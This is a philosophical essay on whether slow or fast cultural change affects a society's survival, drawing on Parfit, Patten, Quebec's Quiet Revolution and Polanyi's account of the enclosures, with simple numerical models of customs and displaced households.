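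A society is passed on only when new people learn it. From one month to the next, the same adults mostly carry on with what they already know. But one generation never replaces another at a single moment. Children are born every week, and they learn from grandparents, older siblings and each other as well as from their parents. "Generation" is a convenient name for this continuous process, and its length is partly a convention. Giuliano and Nunn used 20 years, which would put the limit at 3.4% a year, and 30 years would put it at 2.3%. This imprecision is tolerable because the two limits differ by a factor of only about one and a half, and both are far below the 50% a year that goes with one-year links.

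If links are very short, the limit applies to the size of each step and hardly restricts speed. With links of a day, for example, a society breaks its chain only by replacing more than half of its practices within a day. For societies, the dispute between Unger and McMahan over replacing a patient's matter becomes a disagreement about how long a link should be.

The figure of half is harder to defend. A society that loses 2.7% of its practices a year keeps 50.4 of every 100 over 25 years, and one that loses 2.8% keeps 49.2. It would be unreasonable to say that only the first society survived. Parfit makes this point about persons by imagining a series of operations. They range from one that gives him a few of the actress Greta Garbo's memories, which he would survive, to one that destroys him and builds a replica of her.

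Parfit concludes that in the middle cases there is no answer to whether he survives. People may draw a line there if they insist, but he thinks it cannot have "intrinsically, either rational or moral significance". In *A Response*, he gives the example of a stereo with about half its parts replaced. Most people would think it an empty question whether this is still the same stereo, because anyone who knows which parts are new already knows everything there is to know. On this view, once someone has listed which customs the fast town kept and which it dropped, there may be no further fact about whether the town survived.

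A defender of the limit can drop the claim that there is a sharp line and hold instead that a society's link to its past weakens by degrees. Parfit observes that some people care less about their distant future because less of what they now are, such as their hopes, loves and ideals, will survive into it. He argues that this cannot be irrational if connections are what matter. Similarly, someone in the town might care less about its future the less it shares with the present. After ten years, the slow town still has 90 of the old customs and the fast town has none, so this person has more reason to care about the slow town's future.

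After a century, neither town has any of its old customs left. If each old custom counts as one for every year a town keeps it, the slow town's total over the century is 5,000 and the fast town's is 50. This difference is real, and anyone who loves the harvest supper has good reason to want it to last. But the slow town only keeps its old customs for longer, and in the end it loses as many as the fast town.

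### Slow change can lead anywhere

Slow change is not enough for a society to survive in any meaningful sense. Suppose a town of monks becomes a gambling resort over 250 years, with each generation keeping half of the practices of the one before. After ten generations, fewer than one in a thousand of the original practices remain. Each generation is still linked to the one before, so if survival required only that, the town would have survived as fully as one that kept nine-tenths of its customs.

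Counting links can also rank societies wrongly. Suppose another town always keeps the same 40 customs, including its language, its religion and its way of burying the dead, while the other 60 are fashions that are all replaced every generation. Only 40% of its customs pass from one generation to the next, so the chain breaks every 25 years. Yet after a thousand years the town still has 40 of its original customs, whereas the monks' town lost nearly everything in 250 years. Almost anyone would say that the town with the lasting core had survived better. The ranking depends heavily on treating every custom as equal, so that a burial rite counts no more than a style of hat.

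One response, which David Lewis applied to persons, is to require direct connections as well as a chain. According to the lecture handout *Lewis* (2001), each stage of a person must be directly connected to every other stage, not only to the next. A person is the largest possible collection of stages that meets this condition. If a human body lived so long that its later stages were no longer directly connected to its earlier ones, as Methuselah's might, it would belong to different persons at different times.

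If any two stages of a society had to share at least a quarter of their practices, a society at the 25-year limit could last no more than 50 years, because by then it would keep only a quarter of its original practices. At half that speed of change, it could last 100 years. Speed would then determine how long a society could last, and no speed above zero would let it last forever.

The drawback is that societies would overlap. A new collection of stages would begin at every moment, so many societies would exist in the same place at once. *Is connectedess necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) objects to the same consequence for persons, where one body may embody several people at once, and concludes that Lewis's view is highly implausible. The consequence is easier to accept for societies, because people already say that Victorian England ended while England went on, and few see a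 contradiction.

Parfit raises a related difficulty about a person who divides into two. Lewis says that there were two people all along, which Parfit compares to saying that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. A similar difficulty arises for a town that changes without dividing, because how many societies exist there today depends partly on what its customs will be in 50 years.

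*Personal Reboot and Survival* (2020) compares Lewis's argument about extremely long psychological change with Scott Campbell's about very rapid change, and concludes that critics of both focus on a mismatch in time between connections and chains. Both kinds of mismatch appear among the towns. The monks' town has an unbroken chain but almost no direct connections, while the town with the lasting core has direct connections across a thousand years but a chain that breaks in every generation. A plausible account of a society's continuity would have to give some weight to both connections and chains, and Parfit thought connections were more important.

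The requirement about causes might also explain why some changes seem to end a society. On the narrowest version of Parfit's account, a person's character can change radically with age or through their own efforts without breaking the chain. The chain breaks if someone tampers with their brain and causes radical changes they did not want, even if the resulting character and the time taken are the same. A rule about who controls children's upbringing could separate the slow town from the garrisoned one in the same way, without any reference to speed.

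### Hume on changes nobody notices

David Hume's explanation of why slow change seems harmless, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), does not require any limit on change. He thinks that a thing that gains or loses a part is, strictly speaking, no longer the same thing, but people go on calling it the same when their minds pass easily from one stage to the next. This depends partly on the size of the change relative to the whole. Nobody would call the earth a different planet because it had gained or lost a mountain, but a few inches might be enough to make a small object count as a new one. It also depends on how gradual the change is. If it comes on slowly enough, the observer never feels an interruption and goes on using the old name.

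On this explanation, the slow town has lost as much as the fast one, but its people never reached a moment that would have made them say so. Suppose that one of two sisters born in the slow town stays there, while the other emigrates at 20 and comes back at 80 to find 60 of the 100 customs gone. The sister who stayed says it is the same town, and the one who left says she doesn't know the place. Both are talking about the same streets with the same history, so if slowness had preserved the town, it would have preserved it for both of them. Hume can explain their disagreement without supposing that either has missed a fact.

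A defender of the limit can answer that overlap does not depend on anyone noticing it. If the town that drops one custom at each New Year's meeting and the town that drifts lose customs at the same rate, the generations in each have the same amount in common, even though the first town notices every change and the second may notice none. Someone could measure this overlap from parish registers and old diaries. Hume's explanation is about why slow change seems harmless, and the count of shared practices doesn't depend on how the change seems.

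Hume's claim about strict identity also applies to every change, fast or slow. If nothing that changes is strictly the same afterwards, then neither town is the same, and people still have to decide what to care about instead of strict identity. Connections and chains are a reasonable answer, and Hume comes close to giving it when he says that a republic can change its members, laws and constitution and remain the same republic, because its members give rise to others who carry it on.

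Hume's example of a river is harder to answer for someone who defends a limit on how much a society can change in a generation. All the water in a stretch of river changes in less than a day, yet people call it the same river for centuries because they expect rivers to change constantly. If Hume is right, people who grew up expecting nearly all their customs to change in every generation would likewise think of their society as the same one. A defender of the limit has to say that these people would be mistaken, and would be living in a new society every 25 years without knowing it. The defender could cite the number of practices these people had failed to keep, but they could accept that number and still ask why a society must keep its practices to remain the same when a river doesn't have to keep its water.

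## Traditions that exist only if they are given time

Some of the things a society values take a long time to form, such as a craft that masters pass to apprentices, a body of legal precedent, or a feast that people keep because their grandparents kept it. A civilization made up partly of such things would lose them if it changed fast enough, even if its people understood and welcomed the change. This is a second argument for the constitutive view.

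### Why a tradition needs years

A craft takes years to pass on because people cannot learn it from instructions alone. VoegelinView's *Disposition, Not Ideology* explains how the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott illustrated this with a cookbook. Anyone who follows the recipes will probably produce acceptable dishes, but the book only summarizes what cooks already know how to do. Apprentices learn the rest by working beside a master. If guitar makers train for seven years and then work for ten more before taking an apprentice, the fourth maker in a line finishes training 58 years after the first began. Better teaching would shorten that, so the time a craft needs depends on how quickly people learn.

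Precedent takes time to develop because judges learn what a rule means by applying it to disputes that nobody foresaw when it was made. A large country may produce as many disputes in a year as a small one does in a century, which can shorten the wait. But ordinary cases, however many, cannot test how a rule about debts works in a recession.

The feast needs generations, and better teaching or record-keeping cannot replace them. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains why this might matter in "The Normativity of Tradition", which the University of Notre Dame's *Scheffler* excerpts at length. He starts with a dilemma. If people follow a tradition just because others did so before, then everything anyone has ever done would be a reason to do it again, which is absurd. If they follow it for the values it embodies, those values are the reason, and the tradition adds no further reason.

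Scheffler replies that some reasons for keeping a tradition exist only because the tradition does. People who keep the feast can be loyal to the particular people who kept it before them, and can draw on more experience than one life provides. They also join what he calls a "custodial chain" of people who preserve what they value and hand it on, which is possible only if the tradition has already lasted for some time.

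His argument gives duration a value, but it supports limiting the amount of change rather than its speed. Someone who keeps the feast acts as others acted before her birth and will act after her death, at least "in relevant respects". The menu may change every year if it isn't one of those respects. Speed matters to her mainly when she looks ahead. If she expects her neighbours to drop the feast within ten years, she can still see herself as its heir but hardly as someone handing it on.

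The biblical scholar Tobolowsky doubts that a tradition must be old. He thinks a story is a tradition if people treat it as one and it works like one, even if a scholar could show that it is quite recent. That seems right for some purposes, since a newly invented feast can bring a town together as well as an ancient one. But if the townspeople learn that a brewery invented their harvest supper twelve years ago, they can no longer keep it out of loyalty to their great-grandparents, though they may still keep it because they enjoy eating together.

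Kumar (2018) objects in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value* that most of Scheffler's reasons treat tradition as a means to something else. For example, shared conventions are valued because they save effort, and stored experience is worth having only if it helps people judge well now. Kumar also asks why a family, or even an awareness of shared genes, couldn't give people the same sense of reaching beyond their own lives that tradition does.

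The first part of this objection does little to weaken the argument from time, because useful things can also take years to make. If farmers trust a planting rule because it has held through forty harvests, nobody can have such a rule after two. The second part is more damaging, because if family ties give people what they wanted from tradition, a society could replace its traditions quickly without losing anything they cared about, as long as families held together.

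### How old a tradition is and how fast it is changing

How long a tradition has lasted is different from how fast it is changing now. In July 1966 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, announced that it would no longer always follow its own earlier decisions, which it had treated as binding since at least 1898. This changed a central rule of the centuries-old common law in a day, but the common law continued, and lawyers still cited the old cases.

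The judges gave a reason that other lawyers could assess: following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law's development. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that reasons of this kind keep a tradition going. In a passage from *After Virtue*, quoted in Waggish's *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition*, he says that a tradition in good order is partly an argument about its own purpose. A hospital's common life, for example, is partly a continuing argument about what good medicine is. He calls a tradition "always dying or dead" when it becomes "Burkean", meaning that it has settled into reverence for what people have inherited.

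MacIntyre's account therefore supports change with reasons that insiders can follow, and it counts against a tradition that hardly changes because its members have stopped arguing. Suppose surgeons at one hospital persuade each other to wash their hands, and everyone there adopts the practice within a month. At a second hospital, managers rent out the wards to paying guests one by one over a century, until it has become a hotel without anyone ever discussing the change. The first hospital has the better claim to have continued its tradition, although it changed much faster. Arguing takes time, but people can argue for decades and then change the practice overnight.

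Legal theorists and historians of ideas have also questioned the idea that tradition is fixed. In *Law as Tradition*, Krygier argues that tradition is central to almost all legal systems and disputes the usual view that tradition and change are opposed. *On Tradition* rejects defining a tradition by a set of unchanging features.

Duration and speed are still connected, because customs that people keep replacing never grow old. Suppose that people can value a custom as handed down only after 50 years, about two generations, and that all the original customs in both towns were older than that. The towns then have the following numbers of customs at least 50 years old.

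| Years since the changes began | Slow town | Fast town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0 |
| 25 | 75 | 0 |
| 75 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 |

For half a century the fast town has no handed-down customs, and then it has a full set. The slow town drops to 50 and stays there for as long as it keeps replacing a custom a year. Anyone who objects to the fast town because traditions need time should, by the same reasoning, prefer it to the slow town from about the fiftieth year onwards. By the end of the century, both towns will have replaced all their original customs.

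If the fast town never stopped, though, and replaced all its customs every year, it would never have traditions in Scheffler's sense. In a society that replaces 2.7% of its customs a year at random, about a quarter are over 50 years old. In one that replaces 10% a year, about one in 200 are. Traditions are therefore compatible with a short burst of very fast change, but not with everything changing fast indefinitely.

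### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards what exists now, whatever its age. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he holds that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something more valuable. They may value it for its special relation to them, or as the particular thing it is and not merely for how much value it has. He considers more briefly the idea that people must accept some things as given. He admits that conservatism has a drawback, calling it "an expensive taste" in a passage that Philosophy, et cetera (2008) quotes.

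The same blog post objects that Cohen treats a bias as a principle. People would not want to swap the friends and relatives they love for strangers they would get on with even better. This may show only that love distorts preferences, in a way that is fortunate but not strictly rational.

Even if Cohen is right, his argument supports little change rather than slow change. A village that takes down a beautiful old bridge one stone a week over ten years loses it, as does a village that blows its bridge up in an afternoon. The first village's people have longer to look at the bridge, but Cohen's reason for keeping it applies equally to both.

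Two responses to Cohen give time a role again. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants to produce as much value as possible can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. An old bridge often has more historical significance than a new one, so a better-built replacement may be worth less overall. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) instead bases the reason to preserve things on the attachments people form to things that are part of their lives. Breaking an attachment is painful, so people have a reason to spare a thing that somebody is attached to.

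Slow change does not necessarily break fewer attachments than fast change. If each town has 1,000 people, all attached to every custom currently in use, the fast town breaks 100,000 attachments when it drops 100 customs in one year. The slow town drops one custom a year and breaks the same number over a century. The slower pace spreads the losses over more people, but anyone who lives there for 80 years still suffers 80 of them. The slow town does better only if it stops teaching each custom to children long before dropping it, so that few people still love it when it goes, or if a hundred losses in one year hurt more than a hundred spread out. Both possibilities concern the effects of speed, so they belong to the instrumental view.

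Oakeshott's 1956 essay "On Being Conservative" also rests on attachment. In the extracts given in Gauthier's *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*, Oakeshott explains that people of conservative temperament esteem the present for its familiarity and not for its links with "a remote antiquity". On this account a custom needs only enough time for people to get used to it, not generations. If that takes five years, the slow town always has about 95 familiar customs, while a town that went on replacing 20 a year would never have any. As in Weber's model, speed matters only relative to the time new things take to settle in.

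Oakeshott explicitly recommends a slow pace, but for a different reason. His advice, reproduced in *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd* (Pollack, 2009), includes pausing to observe the consequences of each change and adjust to them, much as Burke had urged. He values slowness here as a means of adjusting to change. He also prefers innovations that resemble growth, in that the existing situation already hints at them. Such a change can be quick. A town that has long let women speak at its meetings might give them the vote in one evening, and few who attended would find it alien.

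### Losing everything old at once

One objection is that this argument applies only to some parts of a civilization. A country can replace its telephone system or tax forms at any speed, because nobody values them for having lasted. Kumar observes that even the most committed traditionalist identifies with only some features of a tradition. So the argument may justify protecting a few slow-growing things, but not limiting how fast the civilization as a whole changes.

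A defender can reply that the slow-growing parts support the rest, so losing them all together is worse than the sum of the separate losses. Oakeshott suggests why in a passage reproduced in The Tory Imagination's *The Great Eternal Now* (2013). He describes a community's identity as "an unbroken rehearsal of contingencies", meaning roughly the habits it happens to have and keeps practising. He thinks people can absorb a change by relying on familiar things that it doesn't threaten, which he compares to putting weight on the foot that is "most firmly placed". When the Maasai had to move to a reserve in Kenya, they made the new land theirs by giving its hills, plains and rivers the names of the ones they had left.

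The destruction of the Temple in Jerusalem in the year 70 is a harder test, because it ended the sacrifices at the centre of Jewish worship, and the community had not chosen this. Rabbis developed a system of public prayer to replace them. In the Talmud, God assures Abraham that when his descendants read the order of the sacrifices, it will count as offering them. The tradition survived the sudden loss of its central rite because it still had its texts and people who knew how to interpret them.

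MacIntyre opens *After Virtue* by imagining what happens when too little of a tradition remains. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition* traces the scenario to a science-fiction novel by Walter Miller. Mobs and then a government destroy the natural sciences and those who teach them. Later generations try to revive science from charred pages and odd bits of theory, using its words but no longer knowing what they were for. Almost anyone would agree that physics has not survived there, even though people still repeat many of its sentences.

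The survivors needed some living tradition from which to recover the others, and this sets a kind of speed limit. Suppose a society has five traditions, in law, religion, farming, music and cooking, and a replacement takes 50 years to become a mature tradition. If one mature tradition is always enough, the society can replace four on a single day and the fifth 50 years later. If it always needs four, it can replace only one every 50 years and cannot replace the last until year 200. Each replacement can happen overnight, and only the intervals have to be long. Since a custom cannot become 50 years old any faster, this limit is constitutive if a society really needs mature traditions to survive.

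It is doubtful that a town needs mature traditions. A town founded last year has no traditions of its own, so a town can exist without them for a time. The defender has to make the narrower claim that a town without any mature tradition cannot count as the old town surviving. Even this is difficult to maintain for the fast town, which voted after long debate to replace all 100 customs. Its people still remember the old customs, and they are still the children and neighbours of those who kept them. They also voted in a town meeting that may well be older than any of them. If the meeting is not itself one of the 100 customs, the town kept one mature tradition throughout its year of change and used it to decide on all the rest.

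## Theories on which control, not speed, keeps a culture alive

Perhaps the fast town survived its year because its own people ran the change from start to finish. On this account, a culture's survival depends on who is in charge of it, and the number of customs lost and the speed of the loss don't matter in themselves. The political philosophers Will Kymlicka and Alan Patten have developed versions of this view. Both write about minorities whose members want the state to help preserve their culture, a demand that makes sense only if people can tell a culture that has changed from one that has disappeared.

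### Kymlicka and Quebec's Quiet Revolution

Kymlicka distinguishes a culture's "character", roughly the values and customs its members have at a given time, from the cultural community or "structure" that lasts while the character changes. Patten reports that Kymlicka thinks it "right and proper" for members to change the character by their own choices, but objects when outsiders' choices threaten the culture's survival.

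His example is Quebec, the mainly French-speaking province of Canada, in the Quiet Revolution, a rapid secularization usually dated from the provincial election of June 1960. Until then, the Catholic Church ran nearly all the schools, hospitals and social services for French speakers. In 1951 there was one priest, nun or monk for every 90 Catholics, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Secularism in Quebec*. The new Liberal government took over all three services. According to Seljak's *Why the Quiet Revolution was "Quiet"* (1996), the state bureaucracy grew by 42.6% between 1960 and 1965. The birth rate also fell steeply. Seljak quotes the sociologist Hubert Guindon, who wrote that "centuries – not decades" separated the Quebec of the 1950s from that of the 1980s in everything but calendar time.

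Churchgoing collapsed too, though less suddenly. *The Decline of Devotion*, Pinto's article for the NATO Association of Canada, cites polls in which 88% of Quebec Catholics went to mass every week in 1957, 85% in 1965, 65% in 1970 and 6% in 2008. Attendance barely moved while the government was beginning its reforms, then dropped by four points a year in the late 1960s. *Quebec's Bishops Hope Their Dwindling Church Will Rebound* (Christianity Today, 1984) reports that the bishops put regular attendance at only 60% in 1960 and 25% by the time of their report. The size of the fall is uncertain, because people may overstate their churchgoing to pollsters and "regular" need not mean weekly. Quebec changed who ran its institutions within a couple of decades but took about two generations to lose its habit of churchgoing.

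Kymlicka holds that the culture survived all this because only its character changed, and French-speaking Quebecers changed it themselves. But he says little about how to recognize a culture's structure. Patten notes that Kymlicka calls the definition of cultural communities a "vexed problem" while insisting that we know they exist. Bogoros (1994), in *Culture and the Abstract Individual*, a master's thesis on Kymlicka, argues that the distinction between character and structure does not hold up. In Quebec, for example, if you take away the Church, the schools it ran and the large families, the obvious thing left is the French language. But a language is one more thing that people share, so anyone who calls it the structure has picked out one part of the character as essential.

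### Patten's social lineage account

To fill this gap, Patten first considers reading Kymlicka's remark as a criterion on which a culture continues when its members choose the changes and disappears when outsiders impose them. He rejects this because of a case he takes from John Terborgh. Misael, a Machiguenga man from the remote Peruvian Amazon, is a legendary archer. Nobody forces him to leave, but he moves his family to a river port with a better school, where he has to take menial work. His children will grow up speaking Spanish among people who are mostly not Machiguenga, and if enough families do the same, the culture will be gone in a generation or two. Its members would have made all the choices themselves, so choice cannot be enough for continuity.

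Patten argues that a culture continues when its existing members control the formation of newcomers, who are usually the next generation but can also be immigrants. By formation he means everything that shapes people's beliefs and values, including family, school, work, government, the media and language. Members control a school, for example, if they hold most of the important posts, if most of the pupils come from their families, or both. A culture is lost if its members lose control of all formation, whether somebody takes it from them or they give it up.

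On this account, Quebec's culture clearly survived the Quiet Revolution, because French-speaking Quebecers had brought up the generation that made it, and that generation brought up the next. How much the second generation had in common with the first does not matter. Patten compares a culture to a species, which many biologists define by descent within an isolated population, not by a list of traits. A culture can split, as a species can. The French and the French Canadians of 1800 were two cultures, yet both continued the French culture of 1600. Continuity is therefore a weaker relation than identity, as Parfit thought it was for persons.

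He avoids defining a culture by shared beliefs and values, partly because the members of any large group disagree about what they value and agree with outsiders about a great deal. So no list of beliefs fits all of them and nobody else. Requiring most of the items on a longer list doesn't help, because a high threshold excludes some members and a low one includes outsiders. Such a definition also leaves too little room for change, since the culture would end whenever its members revised those beliefs. And a government that set out to protect the beliefs would have to protect them against the members who reject them.

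These reasons count more against a fixed list than against the looser test of how many practices two generations share, which doesn't require any particular practice to last. Patten's best evidence against the looser test is his cases. In *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values*, Patten (2013) supplements the case of Quebec with the Pueblo and, as a partial case, the Irish, who abandoned their languages but remained distinct peoples.

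Terborgh's defence of his example comes close to a claim about speed. His critics pointed out that the Machiguenga had always been changing, through contact with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries, and rubber and oil companies. Terborgh answered that those changes had been "incremental", whereas the present one was "fundamental". Patten agrees that the culture is being lost but disagrees with this explanation, because a culture might survive even a fundamental change. In his view, the new development is that other people are now bringing up the children.

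### The same change at two speeds

Neither theory treats speed as a factor, so changing the speed alone should not change what either concludes. Suppose outsiders replace all 30 teachers in the town's school, either in one summer or at a rate of one a year for 30 years, and take over its workplaces and newspapers at the same pace. Either way, outsiders end up in control. In the slower case, most of the teachers are local for about 15 more years, which postpones the loss but does not reduce it. Patten's own examples of loss are often slow, such as states absorbing minorities over generations through an official language, national schools, military service and broadcasting.

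The theories disagree in other cases, because Kymlicka's remark turns on who chose a change and Patten's account on who brings up the young.

| | If members' choices decide | If control of upbringing decides |
|---|---|---|
| The town votes to replace all its customs within a year | Continues | Continues |
| A garrison bans the customs but leaves families, schools and work alone | In danger | Probably continues |
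| A garrison bans the customs and takes over the children's upbringing | In danger | Lost |
| Families drop the customs over a century and raise their children in the town | Continues | Continues |
| Families leave over a century and raise their children among strangers | Continues | Lost |

Both theories allow the fast vote, and neither counts the century in the last two rows in a culture's favour. Patten defends a verdict on Quebec like the one in the second row, which may look too lenient. William James Booth had argued that the British conquest of 1759 must count as a break, since the French settlers lost control of their government. Patten replies that the state is only one of the places where people are formed. The British made no wholehearted attempt to assimilate the French speakers, who went on shaping much of their own cultural life.

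Patten's control also differs from deliberate change as this report defines it. If the garrison were the town's own sons, and their commander banned all 100 customs without asking anybody, the change would be unchosen but the town's culture would continue. Booth raises a similar case, in which an authoritarian elite controls how people are brought up. Patten accepts that the culture continues there and treats its value as a separate question. He points out that an illiberal culture also includes a language, a cuisine and everyday customs that people have reason to want to keep.

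### Using control to give a culture up

People who control a culture can use that control to end it. Patten allows that this can happen when they hand upbringing over to someone else, as Misael in effect did. If the town voted unanimously to close its school and send every child to boarding schools abroad, it would be exercising its control for the last time.

The harder case is a town whose people still raise and teach their own children, but teach them the language, religion, history and manners of a neighbouring country they admire, until a visitor cannot tell the children from the neighbours' own. The teachers and parents are all locals, so by Patten's test of continuity the culture has survived. He has a partial answer. He counts a group as having a distinct culture only if the influences that form its members are somewhat separate from those that form other people. Children who know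 the neighbours' language will read their newspapers and take jobs with their firms, so the separation may not last. Until it ends, though, Patten has to say that the old culture survives in these children, even though their only link to it is that its members taught them.

Some Quebecers would have said much the same of the Quiet Revolution. First Things' *Quebec After Catholicism* describes an older view, on which the leaders of French Canada preserved its language and customs because these were bound up with the Catholic faith, and not for their own sake. On that view, Quebec kept its language but gave up the faith that was the reason for preserving it. The record is less clear-cut. An essay on The Immanent Frame, a website about religion and public life, calls Quebec's welfare system in many ways an extension of the Church's work in education, health and the care of the poor. Pinto notes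 that more than 80% of Quebecers still called themselves Catholic in the 2001 census. But Meunier and Perreault (2023), in *Vers un catholicisme du ressenti*, find that the cultural Catholicism dominant since the 1960s has been giving way since 2001, partly because new generations have arrived. If content matters, Quebec's link to its past is still weakening, and we could not learn this by looking only at whether Quebecers control the change.

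### Who counts as being in control

Patten's verdict on Quebec depends on describing the group as French-speaking Quebecers. If the group was Catholic French Canada, whose clergy ran education, its leaders lost control of the schools in the 1960s. Some people said so at the time. Seljak quotes the nationalist François-Albert Angers, who wrote in 1965 that when the state is master everywhere, "the people are masters in none". The Jesuit Richard Arès argued that Catholic families had freely put the Church in charge of education, and that the school reform bill would take away what they had created.

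Booth objects more generally that we can't say control has stayed with the same people unless we already know who they are, and so already have an idea of the culture that is supposed to be continuing. Patten answers that we don't need to identify anyone as a member beforehand. A Somali family that moves to the United States becomes American by going to its schools, taking jobs there and watching its television, although no one thought of them as American before.

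Patten's theory deals well with newcomers. It is less clear that it settles a quarrel between two groups of insiders, but the history of Quebec helps. Seljak describes a new middle class of university-trained officials who had worked in the Church's institutions since the Second World War and objected that clergy kept the best posts. Pinto adds that many of the new leaders had learned to organize in Catholic Action, a movement of lay believers. The clergy had formed the people who displaced them, which is the relation Patten asks for. If officials sent from English-speaking Canada had made the same school reforms, the reforms would look much more like a loss.

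The line between insiders and outsiders is still partly a matter of choice. Patten concedes that which groups count as cultures depends in part on the questions we think are important. His definition of control is also too loose. Under the 2011 version, taken literally, members control a school merely because most of its pupils come from their families. A residential school that the state filled with one Indigenous people's children in order to stamp out their culture would then be under that people's control, though Patten himself calls such schools a brutal attempt to extinguish a culture. In his reply to Booth, he makes control depend on both who takes part and who has authority, which handles this case better.

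### When change is too fast for anyone to be in control

Adults can pass on only what they know. If a town adopts new customs faster than its adults can learn them, someone else may have to teach the children, and the town will then lose control of their upbringing even though it chose every custom.

Weber's arithmetic for an object that keeps getting new parts shows how this could set a speed limit. Suppose a town always has 100 customs and replaces *n* of them a year with customs from elsewhere, and adults need *m* years to learn a new one well enough to teach it. At any time, there are then *nm* customs that only outsiders can teach, provided each custom lasts longer than *m* years. If losing control means outsiders teach at least half of the customs, the town keeps control as long as *nm* is below 50. Better teaching raises the limit, because the town can replace up to 24 customs a year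 when adults need two years to learn one, and up to 99 when they need six months.

The fast town breaks this limit only briefly. If its adults need two years to learn each custom, they can teach all 100 by the end of the third year, so a child will depend on outside teachers for at most three of the 18 years it takes to grow up. Patten's test is about who forms a new generation, which takes much longer than a year. Whether the town survives will depend mostly on who brings up its children during the following two decades. A town that replaced all its customs every year would be in real danger, because each custom would be gone before any adult could teach it.

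Quebec's schools changed hands quickly without this problem. Its reformers already had experience with the institutions they took over, and Pinto describes nuns, priests and monks with advanced training moving into the new public services. A people can keep control of a fast change if enough of them have prepared for it, and in Quebec the preparation had taken decades.

On Patten's account, speed matters only because it can affect control. Too much change in the time adults need to learn can destroy control, and without control the culture does not continue. Patten treats control, but not speed, as part of what continuity consists in. On this account, a town that found good enough teachers among its own people could therefore change at any speed without losing control.

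Even this precondition is weaker than it looks, because control in Patten's sense requires so little. If the townspeople invented their new customs themselves, they would need no outside teachers. Adults and children would learn together, the children probably faster, and everyone shaping the next generation would still be a member of the culture. Patten would have to say that the town was in control, however bewildered its adults were. Most people would say that control also requires the adults to understand what they are passing on and to be able to stop or change it if it goes badly. That stronger kind of control takes time to exercise, and fast change can prevent it even when every teacher, parent and official is a local.

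## Time to adapt

Fast change can take away adults' livelihoods as well as disorient them. People whose work disappears need time to find other work, learn how to do it and perhaps move house. If the old work disappears faster than they can manage this, some of them go hungry, fall ill or leave their families. This is the most familiar argument for slow change. It belongs to the instrumental view because, on this argument, speed is bad only for its effects on people.

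### Polanyi on the enclosures

The classic statement comes from Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), where the chapter "Habitation versus Improvement" describes how English lords enclosed fields and commons under the Tudors and early Stuarts. According to a University of Oxford case study, enclosure changed the legal rights over land and usually put a fence or hedge around it. Villagers could no longer graze animals, draw water or cut wood there, and the owner could use the land as he liked. Many owners turned ploughland into sheep pasture, which employed fewer people, and pulled down the houses.

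Polanyi accepts that this was an economic improvement. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and spinning and weaving the new wool gave work to some of the people who had lost their farms. But he thinks nobody could count on enough of this work appearing in time.

From the 1490s to the 1640s the Crown tried to hold enclosure back, but enclosure continued. Polanyi argues that nineteenth-century historians were wrong to call the laws against it useless, because a law that fails to stop a change may still slow it. Governments often cannot choose the direction of a change, he says, but they may be able to choose its rate. Whether the evicted could find new work before they were ruined depended on "the relative rates of change and adjustment". He believes that England escaped grave damage only because the Crown slowed enclosure to a pace people could bear.

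Polanyi's evidence that the Crown slowed enclosure is thin. He gives no estimate of how fast it would have spread without the laws, and he concedes that they never seem to have obstructed it seriously. Landlords packed juries with their own servants, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture to make it count as ploughland. Li (2018), writing in a student journal, concludes from Tudor proclamations and statutes that the laws of 1489 to 1549 were ineffective, and points to the riots of the 1530s and Kett's Rebellion in 1549. Polanyi's case is stronger for the early Stuarts. The Land Is Ours, a land-rights campaign, quotes the historian W. E. Tate, who dated an active policy against enclosure to about 1607 to 1636, and E. C. K. Gonner, who counted some 600 people fined between 1635 and 1638. But fines imposed after enclosure may have raised money for the king without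 deterring anyone.

In Polanyi's account, the Crown slowed change, but it also gave relief to the victims, encouraged foreign craftsmen to settle and introduced new techniques, all of which could have helped people find new livelihoods sooner. Even if England did come through well, we can't tell from its history how much was due to slower change and how much to faster adjustment.

Economists and historians have also challenged Polanyi's account of the economy. He argued that only a fully developed market economy could be relied on to create new jobs for displaced people, and that Tudor England did not have one. Hodgson (2016), in *Karl Polanyi on Economy and Society*, reports evidence that market societies existed much earlier than Polanyi thought. He also reports Gareth Dale's criticism that Polanyi underestimated how early wage labour developed in England. If Dale is right, more evicted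 people could have found paid work, and the Crown had less need to slow enclosure. Hodgson himself considers the dates less important than Polanyi's loose use of words such as "economic" and "social". Mayhew, in *Markets to Market to Protection*, defends Polanyi's framework and replies that Polanyi knew markets were old. She admits he made other errors, including his claim that Americans felt no need for protection from the market until after 1890. None of these errors affects the idea of comparing two rates, which can be tested without Tudor history.

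### A model of the backlog

Suppose 1,000 households will lose their livelihoods, and 25 households a year can find new ones. If the losses are spread evenly over 50 years, 20 households lose their livelihoods each year, and all of them can find new ones at once. If the losses all come within five years, 200 households lose their livelihoods each year and only 25 find new ones. The number without a livelihood then grows by 175 a year, peaks at 875 in year 5, and takes 35 more years to fall to zero.

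In general, if the losses last *T* years and *a* households a year can find new livelihoods, then

largest backlog = 1,000 − *aT*,

or zero if *aT* is 1,000 or more. With *a* at 25, spreading the losses over 40 years is just enough to prevent a backlog.

| Years over which the losses are spread | Households displaced per year | Largest backlog | Average wait for a new livelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
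| 1 | 1,000 | 975 | 19.5 years |
| 5 | 200 | 875 | 17.5 years |
| 20 | 50 | 500 | 10 years |
| 40 | 25 | 0 | none |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | none |

In each of the first three rows, the last household finds a new livelihood in year 40. Slowing the losses doesn't create new livelihoods sooner, but it lets households keep their old ones while they wait, which is a large benefit if the old ones were tolerable.

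The speed of the losses matters only relative to how quickly households can find new livelihoods. If they could find them eight times as quickly, at 200 a year, all 1,000 households could lose their old livelihoods over five years without any having to wait for a new one. The model works the same way whether sheep, imports or AI destroys the livelihoods.

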